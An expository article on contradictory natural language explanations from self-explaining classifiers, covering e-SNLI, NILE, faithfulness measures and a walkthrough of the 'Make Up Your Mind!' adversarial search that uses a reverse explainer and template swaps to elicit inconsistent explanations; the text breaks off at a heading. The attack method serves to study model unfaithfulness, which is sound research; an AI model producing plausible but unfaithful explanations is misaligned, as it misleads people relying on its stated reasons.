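# Contradictory natural language explanations from neural classifiers

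## What self-explaining classifiers are and how their explanations can contradict

A self-explaining classifier is a machine learning model that outputs a label for each input together with a sentence giving a reason for the label, called a natural language explanation. Explanations are meant to let people check the reason before they rely on the label, but this only works if the reasons are consistent with each other, and sometimes they aren't. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that is asked two questions about the same image. To "Is there an animal in the image?" it answers yes, "because there is a dog in the image". To "Can you see a Husky in the image?" it answers no, "because there is no dog in the image". Either answer would seem reasonable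 alone, but one of the reasons must be false. The paper also reports real contradictions extracted from a trained model.

### The classifier and its tasks

A classifier assigns an input one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter labels an email "spam" or "not spam". Neural classifiers usually compute a probability for each label and output the most probable one. Most cases of contradictory explanations come from two tasks.

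In natural language inference (NLI) the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the label is then "neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs, the SNLI dataset, mostly by showing crowd workers a photo caption and asking for new captions that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the same photo. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors", it is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and it contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". (The label "contradiction" describes the two input sentences. A model that outputs it is not contradicting itself.)

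In visual question answering (VQA), the input is an image and a question in ordinary language, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and the output is an answer. The task can be treated as classification because most answers are short. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, found that 89% of the answers people gave about photographs were a single word. Their model chose among the 1,000 most frequent answers, which made it a classifier with a long list of labels. Newer vision-language models write their answers word by word, but on a yes/no or multiple-choice question they still choose one option from a few.

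### Adding the explanation

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a self-explanatory model as two connected modules: a predictor that produces the label and a generator that produces the explanation. Developers usually train the two together. When the explanations are sentences, the generator typically learns from human-written examples, such as those in e-SNLI, a dataset that adds explanations to the sentence pairs in SNLI. For example, the premise "A woman is walking her dog in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and the explanation is that a woman is a person and that walking in the park implies being there.

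The modules can run in different orders, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the options as probabilities. A predict-then-explain model draws the label from *p*(label | input) and then the explanation from *p*(explanation | input, label). An explain-then-predict model draws the explanation from *p*(explanation | input) and then derives the label from the explanation, either alone or together with the input. A joint model learns *p*(explanation, label | input) in one shared network. Because a predict-then-explain model chooses the label first, its explanation cannot have influenced the label.

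An explanation written as a sentence asserts something, so it can contradict the model's other outputs. Another common kind of explanation scores each input word by its importance to the prediction. These scores can be misleading or unstable, but they can't contradict other outputs in this way, because a score for the word "dog" does not assert that there is a dog.

### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose a VQA model receives a photograph of a kettle on a stove and the question "Is the kettle on the stove?" It outputs "No, because the kettle is standing on the front burner." This is a label–explanation mismatch, because the label is "no" but the explanation supports "yes".

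Suppose the model handles that question properly, but answers "Is someone making tea?" with "Yes, because there is a kettle on the stove" and "Is the stove free?" with "Yes, because there is nothing on the stove". Each label fits its reason, but the two reasons cannot both be true of the same photograph, so they form an inconsistent pair.

Or the model might answer "What colour is the kettle?" with "Blue, because the kettle has a blue body", and keep answering blue however anyone phrases the question. The label agrees with the explanation and the explanations agree with each other, so the only conflict is with the input. A well-known source of this fault, which Camburu mentions, is that a generator may name features that are typical of a class but absent from the input.

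The subject here is mismatches and inconsistent pairs. A reader can often find both in the model's text alone, but catching an error like the blue kettle requires looking at the photograph. An inconsistent pair still carries some information about the input. If the photograph settles whether anything is on the stove, at least one of the two explanations is false, even if the reader doesn't know which.

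Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, separately measured whether an explanation supports the model's answer ("consistency") and whether it agrees with the text the model received ("factuality"). They found that an explanation can have one property without the other. In one example, InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, correctly copied two birth dates, 1835 for George Atzerodt and 1808 for Andrew Johnson, but then answered that Atzerodt was older. In another, it gave 64 as the number of chapters in a manga series where the passage had 24, and its answer matched the false explanation.

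On a synthetic reading task with 250 test questions, InstructGPT's explanations supported its answers 95.2% of the time when the answer came first, but agreed with the passage only 51.6% of the time. When the explanation came first, support fell to 64.8% and agreement with the passage rose to 72.8%. For the three other models tested on this task, support also fell and agreement also rose. All four models are long out of date, so the exact percentages matter little now, but the results still seem useful as evidence that a design can reduce mismatches between answer and explanation while producing more false statements. A low count of one fault therefore doesn't guarantee a low count of the other. Mismatches also still occur. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) documents yes/no verdicts on code accompanied by rationales for the opposite verdict.

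### What has to stay the same

"There is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog in the image" contradict each other only if they describe the same image. Camburu and colleagues therefore split each input into a context part, which stays fixed, and a variable part, which they change to look for inconsistent pairs. In VQA, the context part is the image and the variable part is the question, so the two sentences conflict even if the questions differ. In their NLI experiments, they fix the premise and vary the hypothesis.

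Some explanations conflict even when their inputs share no context. "A woman is a person" and "a woman is not a person" are general claims about the world, so no premise or image could make both true. For such pairs, the context part is empty and the whole input can vary. This is common in NLI, where many explanations state background knowledge ("a dog is an animal") and don't refer to the premise.

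In other pairs, the conflict doesn't show in the sentences themselves. Camburu and colleagues imagine a recommender system that advises a user against one film "because it is a horror movie" and recommends another to the same user for the same reason. Both films may well be horror movies, but the first explanation implies that the user dislikes horror and the second that the user likes it. The context part is the user, and a program that only looked for an added "not" would miss the pair.

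Even when the context is fixed, it can be unclear whether two sentences contradict each other. Bowman and colleagues faced this problem when they designed SNLI. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe one event, and is neutral towards it otherwise. But if annotators always assumed a single event, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", which is absurd. They therefore had both sentences describe the same scene, which they concede reduces the problem without removing it. Explanations have the same problem, since "the man is sitting" and "the man is standing" can both be true of a photograph with two men in it. Someone has to judge whether the explanations are about the same man.

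### Plausible, faithful, correct

What a contradiction reveals about a model depends on what we take its explanations to describe. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's prediction. Researchers had often conflated the two. Camburu also distinguishes faithfulness from correctness, which is whether the explanation gives a valid argument for the right answer, regardless of how the model got there.

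An explanation can be correct and plausible without being faithful. Agrawal and colleagues note that a model can answer "What color is the banana?" with "yellow" without using the image, because bananas are usually yellow. A version of their model that received only the questions scored 50.4%, compared with 57.8% for the version that also received images. Suppose a question-only predictor were paired with a generator that wrote "because the banana in the picture is yellow". The sentence would be true and any user would accept it, but the predictor would not have used the picture to reach its answer.

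Training tends to favour plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg specifically discuss text generators that learn from human-written explanations, the design considered here, and say that plausibility dominates in them and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the prediction. The judge could not detect this by reading carefully, because anyone able to tell whether the reason was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful and would rather measure faithfulness by degree, but there is still no agreed way to do so. Sun calls measuring faithfulness an open problem because nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning to compare it with the explanation.

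### Two readings of an inconsistent pair

Contradictions are attractive as evidence because a reader can detect them without access to the model's reasoning. Camburu and colleagues argue that when two explanations contradict each other, at least one of them misdescribes the decision it accompanies, or at least one of the decisions was faulty, or both.

When two explanations contradict each other, either at least one is unfaithful or at least one of the decisions rested on a falsehood. Suppose both explanations in the Husky example are faithful. Then the model relied on there being a dog when it answered the animal question, and on there being no dog when it answered the Husky question. One of these is false of the image, so one decision rested on a falsehood. If both decisions instead rested only on true facts about the image, then the false explanation cannot be an accurate report of its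 decision.

Two explanations can contradict each other even if both faithfully report the model's reasoning. Suppose the image in the Husky example does contain a dog. The model may detect the dog when it processes the image with the animal question but miss it when it processes the image with the Husky question. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in the decision about the Husky. This can happen in the 2015 model of Agrawal and colleagues, for example, because the network multiplies the image's representation by the question's, element by element. The later layers therefore never receive the image on its own, and their input changes with the question.

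The same outputs, word for word, could also come from a model that makes both decisions soundly. Suppose the dog is a poodle and the model detects it both times. It correctly answers that there is an animal and that there is no Husky, but the generator attaches a stock phrase, "because there is no dog in the image", to the second answer. That explanation is unfaithful. Both labels are correct, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

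Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, hold that if an explanation is inconsistent, the model must have reached its answer by different reasoning from what the explanation gives. They mean inconsistency between an explanation and the model's behaviour, as when the model keeps its answer after an edit that undercuts the stated reason. The inference is reasonable there, because the edit tests whether the answer depends on that reason. It does not apply to the Husky pair, where the two explanations accompany separate decisions and each may fit its own.

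The similarity of the two decisions therefore matters a good deal in judging whether their explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On that assumption, different explanations for similar inputs and similar outputs are a sign of unfaithfulness. The Husky pair doesn't meet this condition, since both the questions and the answers differ. Opposite reasons for the same answer to two near-paraphrases of one question would be stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, though the assumption could still be false of the model.

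Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The Husky example suggests that it is not always necessary when the explanations are for different questions. It does seem insufficient, because the parts of a network that produce the answer might share no parameters with those that produce the explanation, yet their outputs could still always agree. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that nobody can judge faithfulness without examining the model's internals. Camburu and colleagues likewise leave which reading holds for a given pair to further investigation, and say it may vary between pairs.

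## Language inference models that explain a label: e-SNLI and NILE

The first language inference models to explain their labels in full sentences learned from e-SNLI, the dataset of human explanations for SNLI's sentence pairs. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) worried that ordinary SNLI classifiers could get the right label without understanding the sentences. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses, so a classifier can do quite well without reading the premise. A network that saw only the hypotheses got 66 of the first 100 test labels right. When a similar network had to write explanations, it scored only 6.83 out of 100, even with partial credit, which suggests that a correct explanation is much harder to produce from the hypothesis alone than a correct label.

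### How people wrote the explanations

The explanations came from 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and had to explain why that label was correct. The workers were therefore justifying labels they had not chosen themselves.

Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a sentence using those words. For an entailment, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for a contradiction, at least one in each sentence. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, a rule meant to stop them confusing the two sentences. One worker explained the contradiction between "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

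Annotators were also asked to write explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women". This is probably one reason so many e-SNLI explanations state general facts.

Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation for each of about 549,000 training pairs and three for each of the nearly 20,000 validation and test pairs, or roughly 608,000 in all. They graded a random 1,000 by hand, giving partial credit when a worker mentioned only some of the required arguments. The error rate was 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. The overall figure looks a little low, since the three rates average about 12% and SNLI has roughly equal numbers of each label. Entailment was the hardest because workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise,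 and many gave just one argument. Many entailed hypotheses also nearly repeat part of the premise, and workers tended to restate them instead of explaining the entailment.

Workers also used stock phrasings that differed by label. For neutral pairs they wrote "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", for entailments "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", and for contradictions "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]". Explanations made by pasting whole sentences into these templates were uninformative, so the researchers searched for close matches, which made up 11% of the dataset, and collected new explanations for them.

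This removed many of the copies, but the explanations still tend to follow templates. An explanation for an entailment tends to say that one thing implies another, and an explanation for a neutral pair that it doesn't. Camburu and colleagues (2019) attributed this to the task and to SNLI itself, since nobody had told the workers to write this way. They used the templates to search for contradictory explanations.

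### Choosing the label first

The 2018 predict-then-explain model adds an explanation generator to InferSent, an existing NLI classifier. It processes a pair in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the premise into a vector *u* of 4,096 numbers and the hypothesis into a vector *v* of the same length. The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions.
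2. The model joins these into one longer vector, *f* = [*u*, *v*, |*u* − *v*|, *u* ⊙ *v*]. The last two parts are the difference and the product of *u* and *v*, entry by entry, and they make it easier to compare the sentences.
3. A classifier takes *f* and predicts one of the three labels.
4. A decoder, which is another LSTM, generates the explanation from *f* one word at a time. The model places the label in front of the explanation as its first word, so every later word can depend on it.

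During training that first word is always the correct label. In use it is whichever label the classifier has predicted, right or wrong.

Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

*L* = α *L*(label) + (1 − α) *L*(explanation)

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output. The explanation loss is a sum over all the words of a sentence, so it is much larger than the label loss, and the weight α compensates for this. Camburu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation set.

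The model labelled 83.96% of the test pairs correctly, against 84.01% for InferSent without explanations, so generating explanations barely reduced accuracy. But when the researchers graded the first 100 test examples by hand, only 34.68% of the explanations for the 80 correctly labelled examples were correct. On MultiNLI, a dataset with many genres of written and spoken English, the model labelled 57.16% of the pairs correctly, but only 1.92% of the explanations that the researchers graded for correctly labelled pairs were correct.

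Some explanations for wrong labels were reasonable arguments. One premise described three young men in hoods "standing in the middle of a quiet street facing the camera", and the hypothesis was that they were posing for a picture. The correct label was entailment, but the model predicted neutral. It explained that being in the middle of a street "doesn't mean they are posing for a picture", without mentioning that the men were facing the camera.

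### Writing the explanation first

The explain-then-predict model has two separately trained networks. The first reads the premise and hypothesis and writes an explanation, without receiving a label. The second predicts the label from the explanation alone.

Camburu and colleagues built versions of this model with and without attention, which lets the decoder use individual words from both sentences as it generates text.

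| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations among correctly labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict, no attention | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Writing the explanation first seems to lower accuracy by about two points and nearly double the share of correct explanations. The models differ in more than the order of writing, though. About half of the gain came with attention, which the predict-then-explain model lacked. The researchers also chose the predict-then-explain model's settings for label accuracy, and the other models' settings for how well they predicted human explanations. The percentages in the last column come from the same 100 hand-graded examples, so each could easily be off by ten points. Chance can't explain a gap of thirty points, but it might explain part of the fifteen-point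 gap between the two models without attention.

### Reading the label off the explanation

The explain-then-predict design works only if the label can be inferred from the explanation. To check this, Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the explanations alone, and it predicted the correct label for 96.83% of SNLI's test set.

They point out that this isn't true of explanations in general. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park", so the explanation alone doesn't reveal the label. But a worker explaining the contradiction might instead write that there can't be no person in the park if a woman is there, which does reveal it. The 96.83% therefore depends on how the workers phrased their explanations, and equally correct explanations phrased differently could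 have produced a much lower figure.

An explain-then-predict model trained on e-SNLI should rarely produce a label–explanation mismatch, since it predicts the label from the explanation, which usually makes the label obvious. But the design does nothing to prevent inconsistent pairs, and the 2019 search found many of them in the version with attention.

### NILE: an explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, doubted that writing an explanation first makes it the reason for the label. They argue that the network writing the explanation has learned to explain the correct label, so it has to work out the label before it starts. It then writes in the style typical of that label, and the other network only needs to recognise the style. An explanation beginning "Just because", for example, would lead to "neutral" almost regardless of what followed. If so, the model is explaining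 a label it has already chosen, as in the predict-then-explain model. Their evidence was the label-specific phrasing and the contradictions already found in the model's explanations, which fit the argument but don't prove it.

NILE writes an explanation for every label before choosing a label. It has three generators, each a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each generator is trained only on explanations for one label, which is entailment, contradiction or neutral. For every new pair, each generator writes an explanation for its own label, even when that label is clearly wrong. An "explanation processor", based on a language model called RoBERTa, then scores the explanations. NILE outputs the label with the highest score and the explanation written for it.

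In one pair from SNLI's validation set, the premise describes a child reaching up to touch the propeller of a plane parked on grass. The hypothesis is "A child is playing with a ball", and the correct label is contradiction. The generators wrote:

- for entailment, "A propeller is a type of ball."
- for contradiction, "A child cannot touch the propeller of a plane while playing with a ball."
- for neutral, that touching the propeller "does not mean the child is playing with a ball".

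The processor now has to give the entailment explanation, "A propeller is a type of ball", a low score because it is false. The simplest version of NILE scores each explanation separately, and Kumar and Talukdar expect the score to reflect whether the explanation is true. Truth alone would not settle this case, because the neutral explanation is true whenever the contradiction explanation is. If a child touching a propeller can't be playing with a ball, then touching a propeller doesn't imply that they are. The processor therefore also has to favour the stronger claim. Another version collects evidence for and against each explanation and counts evidence against the entailment explanation in favour of contradiction, so the obvious falsehood of the propeller explanation should help the processor choose the correct label.

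NILE is designed to generate justifications for opposing labels on every input. For example, given a premise about two men in a bicycle race and a hypothesis about people catching fish, its entailment generator wrote that "catching fish is a form of competition". Counting these opposing explanations as inconsistent pairs would be misleading, because NILE gives only the explanation for the label it predicts as its reason. They are still good evidence that a generator can easily learn to produce justifications for a label whether or not the input supports it.

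Separate explanations also make it possible to test whether the label depends on them. The full form of NILE gives the processor the premise and hypothesis as well as the explanations, which brings back the problem of style. The processor could recognise an entailment-style explanation, check the premise and hypothesis for entailment, and ignore the argument. Kumar and Talukdar tested this by replacing each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. If the processor used the arguments, its accuracy should have fallen sharply. In a version trained without any safeguard, it fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. Most of that version's explanations were correct, but their content had little effect on the label.

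As a safeguard, Kumar and Talukdar added mismatched explanations to the training data and trained the processor to score them lower than the real ones. After this, the swap cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, which is about chance for three labels. The processor was now clearly using something in the content of the explanations, but it may only have been checking that they mentioned the same people and objects as the premise. A random explanation from another pair usually doesn't, and the new training examples taught the processor to reject this sort of mismatch. Kumar and Talukdar accept that other biases could remain.

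The usual measures do not reveal any of this. NILE's test accuracy was 90.73%, against 91.49% for a comparison system that chose the label without using the explanations. Among correctly labelled cases, annotators accepted 90.55% of NILE's explanations and 90.44% of the comparison system's. Kumar and Talukdar also rebuilt the 2018 explain-then-predict model with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and its share of correct explanations rose from 64.27% to 92.47%. Different people graded the two versions, but much of the rise probably came from language models that wrote better.

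### How closely label and explanation are tied in joint models

In NILE's swap test, the researcher replaces the explanation before the system predicts a label. The test cannot be run on a joint model, which produces both from one network. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, studied joint models based on T5, a Google language model. Their model wrote the label and then the explanation as a single string of text, and reached 90.81% accuracy on e-SNLI, against 89.11% for an explain-then-predict system with twice as many parameters. But a large network might learn to label pairs and to imitate human explanations as two unrelated skills, so the researchers devised two tests of whether the labels and explanations are connected.

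One test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the label and the explanation depend on the same processing, both should get worse at about the same level of noise. On e-SNLI, most label changes occurred at noise variances between 15 and 30, and the explanations got worse at similar levels.

In the other test, the researchers hid the input words with the most influence on the label and retrained the model. This worsened the explanations more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words with the most influence on the explanation also worsened the labels more than hiding random words did.

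Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these as necessary but not sufficient properties of a faithful explanation, and even that somewhat overstates the results. Two separate networks that read the same sentences might well pass both tests, since heavy noise would ruin the input for both and the important words would often be the same. Neither test measures whether the reasons given for different inputs agree, so a model could pass both and still contradict itself.

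In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. This is difficult because most explanations "leak" the label. For example, any reader can tell that the label is neutral from the human-written explanation "You can not infer they are at church". The researchers estimated that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak the label. An observer could predict a model's labels almost perfectly from such explanations without learning anything else from them.

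They therefore trained a T5 model as the observer and had it predict the label from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer gets the label right from the explanation alone. Within each group, the gain is the observer's accuracy with both minus its accuracy with only the input. The score, called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), gives the groups equal weight:

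LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 90% to 100%, while the other ten lower it from 80% to 60%. The average gain over all 100 is 7 points, but the LAS score is ½ (10 − 20) = −5 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

Human explanations scored 4.31 on SNLI. A joint model whose generator received the predicted label, as in the 2018 predict-then-explain model, scored 4.34. When the generator didn't receive the label, the score was −15.83, mainly because its non-leaking explanations misled the observer. A system that wrote one explanation per label and then chose a label, much like NILE, scored highest at 6.74. The margins of error for the two best systems are over four points either way, and other random seeds gave scores of −5.55 and −4.66 instead of −15.83. But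 the four designs that Hase and colleagues compared ranked in the same order with every seed.

It makes sense that explanations fit the label better when the generator has access to the label. But a high LAS score doesn't make an explanation faithful, because a generator that could invent a good argument for any label would help the observer as much as one that described how the model actually chose the label.

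Researchers have since replaced all of these systems with general-purpose language models, which give a label and an explanation in either order when prompted. e-SNLI is still in use. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two such models partly on its sentence pairs, rewarding explanations that mentioned an inserted phrase only when it had changed the answer. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 language models on e-SNLI and two other datasets. In one example, the premise given to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the hypothesis was "An older man is outdoors". The model answered "neutral" and explained that he could be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "building"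 to "greyish building", it answered "entailment" and explained that sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors.

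## The 2020 search for contradictory explanations on e-SNLI

Deliberately exposing a model's contradictions requires finding a second input whose explanation conflicts with one the model has already given. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) automated this search in *Make Up Your Mind!*, which appeared at a conference in 2020 and is cited by that year in later work. They ran the search on the explain-then-predict model with attention, which had produced the highest share of correct explanations among the 2018 e-SNLI models.

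Most attacks on language models at the time made a small change to an input and looked for a wrong label. In this search, the new input can be quite different from the old one, as long as it is realistic, but the model has to respond with an entire sentence chosen in advance, which is hard to achieve. Camburu and colleagues mention an earlier attack on text summarisers that only had to make certain words appear in the summary. Its success rate fell from 99% for one word to 37% for three.

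### The algorithm

The search keeps the premise fixed and varies the hypothesis. It relies on a reverse explainer, a second network that receives a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis that would lead to that explanation. The steps are:

1. Train the reverse explainer *R*. If the model gives explanation *e* for premise *p* and hypothesis *h*, then *R* should learn that *R*(*p*, *e*) = *h*.
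2. Run the model on a test input (*p*, *h*) and record its explanation *e*.
3. Write a list of statements that contradict *e*.
4. Give *R* the premise and each statement on the list, and collect the new hypotheses it writes.
5. Run the model on the premise with each new hypothesis and record the new explanations.
6. Keep a new explanation, paired with *e*, if it exactly matches any statement on the list.

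For example, one premise in the test set is "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair", and the hypothesis is "A guy is outside in the snow". The model predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside". The list of statements contradicting this explanation includes "Snowboarding is not done outside". From a statement on the list, the reverse explainer generated the hypothesis "The guy is outside". Given this hypothesis and the same premise, the model predicted contradiction and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside". The search kept the pair because this explanation is on the list.

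The reverse explainer has the same architecture as the network that generates the explanations. On test data it reproduced the original hypothesis word for word 32.78% of the time. An exact match isn't necessary, because several hypotheses can fit one explanation, and the search can use any that leads the model to a statement on the list. A bad hypothesis also can't create a false contradiction by itself. The model will usually generate an unrelated explanation, which matches nothing on the list, and the search continues.

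### Writing the contradicting statements

Camburu and colleagues used two rules to write the lists. One rule deletes "not" or "n't" from the explanation, so "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" becomes "The man is necessarily a prisoner". If an explanation has several negations, the rule deletes one at a time and produces several statements. It never adds a negation, because the result might be ungrammatical.

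The other rule uses the label-specific phrasing of e-SNLI's human explanations, which the model had learned to imitate. Camburu and colleagues listed the dataset's most common templates by hand: 13 for entailment, six for neutral and nine for contradiction, most of them with small variants. The rule finds the template that an explanation fits, extracts the two key phrases, X and Y, and inserts them into the templates for the other two labels. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" explains a contradiction, and the entailment template "X implies Y" turns it into "Eat implies sleep". The new explanations should contradict the original because only one label can be right for a given input.

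The paper works through the explanation "Dog is a type of animal". It contains no "not", so the deletion rule produces nothing. It does fit the entailment template "X is a type of Y", with X = "dog" and Y = "animal". Inserting these into the other templates gives 15 kinds of statement, including:

- from the neutral templates, "not all dog are animal", "dog is not necessarily animal" and "dog does not imply animal"
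- from the contradiction templates, "dog is not animal", "dog is the opposite of animal", "cannot be dog if animal" and "dog and animal are different"

Such statements have poor grammar, but Camburu and colleagues found that the reverse explainer still wrote sensible hypotheses from them, probably because it had been trained on hypotheses written by people.

A more serious problem is that three of the 15 kinds of statement in the paper's example don't contradict the explanation they are meant to. A dog is a type of animal, and it is also true that "dog" and "animal" are different, since many animals aren't dogs. The same goes for "dog is not the same as animal" and "dog is different than animal".

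Camburu and colleagues discarded an input if its explanation had no negation and matched no template, which happened for 2.6% of the test set. That figure is low because e-SNLI's explanations are formulaic. Other tasks would need their own rules. For a self-driving car that explains its actions, they suggest swapping "green light" for "red light", which could yield the explanation "The car accelerates because there is a red light."

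### From 1,044 pairs to a rate of 4.51%

SNLI's test set has 10,000 sentence pairs. Bowman and colleagues exclude from evaluation the roughly 2% on which no three of the five annotators agreed, which leaves 9,824 inputs.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Test inputs | 9,824 |
| Inconsistent pairs found | 1,044 |
| Distinct pairs after removing duplicates | 540 |
| Realistic new hypotheses, in a sample of 100 distinct pairs | 82% |
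| Estimated distinct pairs with a realistic hypothesis | about 443 |
| Success rate (443 ÷ 9,824) | 4.51% |

The count drops from 1,044 to 540 because different hypotheses led to the same pair of explanations, with an average of 1.93 new hypotheses per distinct pair. Each hypothesis is a separate input on which the model fails, so 1,044 is the better count of failures and 540 is the better count of different contradictions.

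The next reduction removes unrealistic hypotheses, since it would be unfair to fault a model for its response to nonsense. Camburu and colleagues read 100 of the distinct pairs and judged that 82 had a new hypothesis that made sense with its premise. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." With a sample this small, the true share could easily be anywhere from the mid-70s to the high 80s in percent, so there are probably between 400 and 480 realistic pairs. They report no similar check of whether the explanations contradicted each other, and assumed that swapping templates between labels would guarantee it.

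The 4.51% is the number of distinct pairs divided by the number of test inputs. One input can lead to several distinct pairs, and several inputs can lead to the same pair, so the figure is also not quite the share of inputs on which the search succeeded. Later work counts the inputs with at least one contradiction, so its percentages are not directly comparable.

Camburu and colleagues call the result alarming because the search is so simple and the model was trained on about 570,000 examples. Whether 4.51% is alarming depends partly on how many of the pairs are real contradictions.

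### Three published pairs

The paper prints eight of the pairs. The snowboarding pair is among the clearest, though "Snowboarding is done outside" is a general statement, and general statements can tolerate exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the example "ravens are black", which is true even though there are a few white ravens. Similarly, indoor ski slopes don't make it false that snowboarding is done outside, or true that it is *not* done outside, so the two explanations still conflict. The labels conflict too, because a premise that entails that a guy is outside in the snow can't contradict the claim that he is outside.

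A pair of explanations about a prisoner is a more doubtful example of a contradiction. The premise is "A man talks to two guards as he holds a drink." For the hypothesis "The prisoner is talking to two guards in the prison cafeteria", the model correctly predicted neutral and generated the explanation "The man is not necessarily a prisoner." For the new hypothesis, "A prisoner talks to two guards", it predicted entailment and generated the explanation "A man is a prisoner."

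Both explanations could be true, because a man who isn't necessarily a prisoner may still be one. "A man is a prisoner" is also ambiguous, because a sentence of this form can be about a whole kind or about one individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "A tiger is striped", which is about tigers in general, with "A tiger is on the front lawn", which is about a particular tiger. The model's sentence is false if it is about men in general, but if it is about the man with the drink, it is a guess that might be right.

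The sentences conflict only when we read them as reasons for their labels. "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" supports "neutral" because the premise leaves the question open, while "A man is a prisoner" supports "entailment" only if the premise settles it, and the premise can't do both. Camburu and colleagues define inconsistent explanations as ones that give contradictory arguments about the inputs and predictions. The prisoner pair meets that definition, but it doesn't clearly meet the stricter test that the two sentences can't both be true.

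The weakest case may be the pair with the premise "Biker riding through the forest." For the original hypothesis, "Man riding motorcycle on highway", the model predicted contradiction with the explanation "Biker and man are different." That label is reasonable, since a forest isn't a highway, but the explanation doesn't mention either place. For the new hypothesis, "A man rides his bike through the forest", the model predicted entailment with the explanation "A biker is a man."

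"Biker" and "man" differ in meaning, but this biker may well be a man. The two explanations contradict each other only if "different" means that a biker can't be a man. The sentence justifies the label only on that reading, but doesn't state it explicitly. The same problem arose with "dog and animal are different", but the search counted this pair as a success.

Four of the eight published pairs, including the one about the prisoner, pair a flat claim with one that something is "not necessarily" so or that one thing "doesn't imply" another. Some of these are still real contradictions. "A woman is a female" conflicts with "The woman is not necessarily female", because the general statement seems to allow no exceptions, much like "dogs are mammals". But "A hockey player in helmet is playing hockey" could be true of the player in the premise even if being a hockey player in a helmet "doesn't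 imply playing hockey". The eight pairs are illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the 540 is doubtful, but they suggest it isn't negligible.

### Why the label usually changes too

In all eight published pairs, the model's label changes along with its explanation. The design makes this likely, because the network that predicts the label receives only the explanation, and the template rule searches for explanations phrased in the style of another label. Camburu and colleagues note that a successful search will very probably change this model's label, although that was not their aim.

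A new label can be correct, because the hypothesis has also changed. But the new label is clearly wrong in the snowboarding pair. It is also wrong in the prisoner pair, since nothing in the premise shows that the man is a prisoner.

The label also doesn't always fit the new explanation. One premise was "Two women and a man are sitting down eating and drinking various items." The model rejected the hypothesis "Three women are shopping at the mall" because "There are either two women and a man or three women." For the new hypothesis, "Three women are sitting down eating", it gave the explanation "Two women and a man are three women", which is false and contradicts the first explanation. This explanation supports entailment, but the model predicted neutral, and the correct label was contradiction.

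### What exact matching misses
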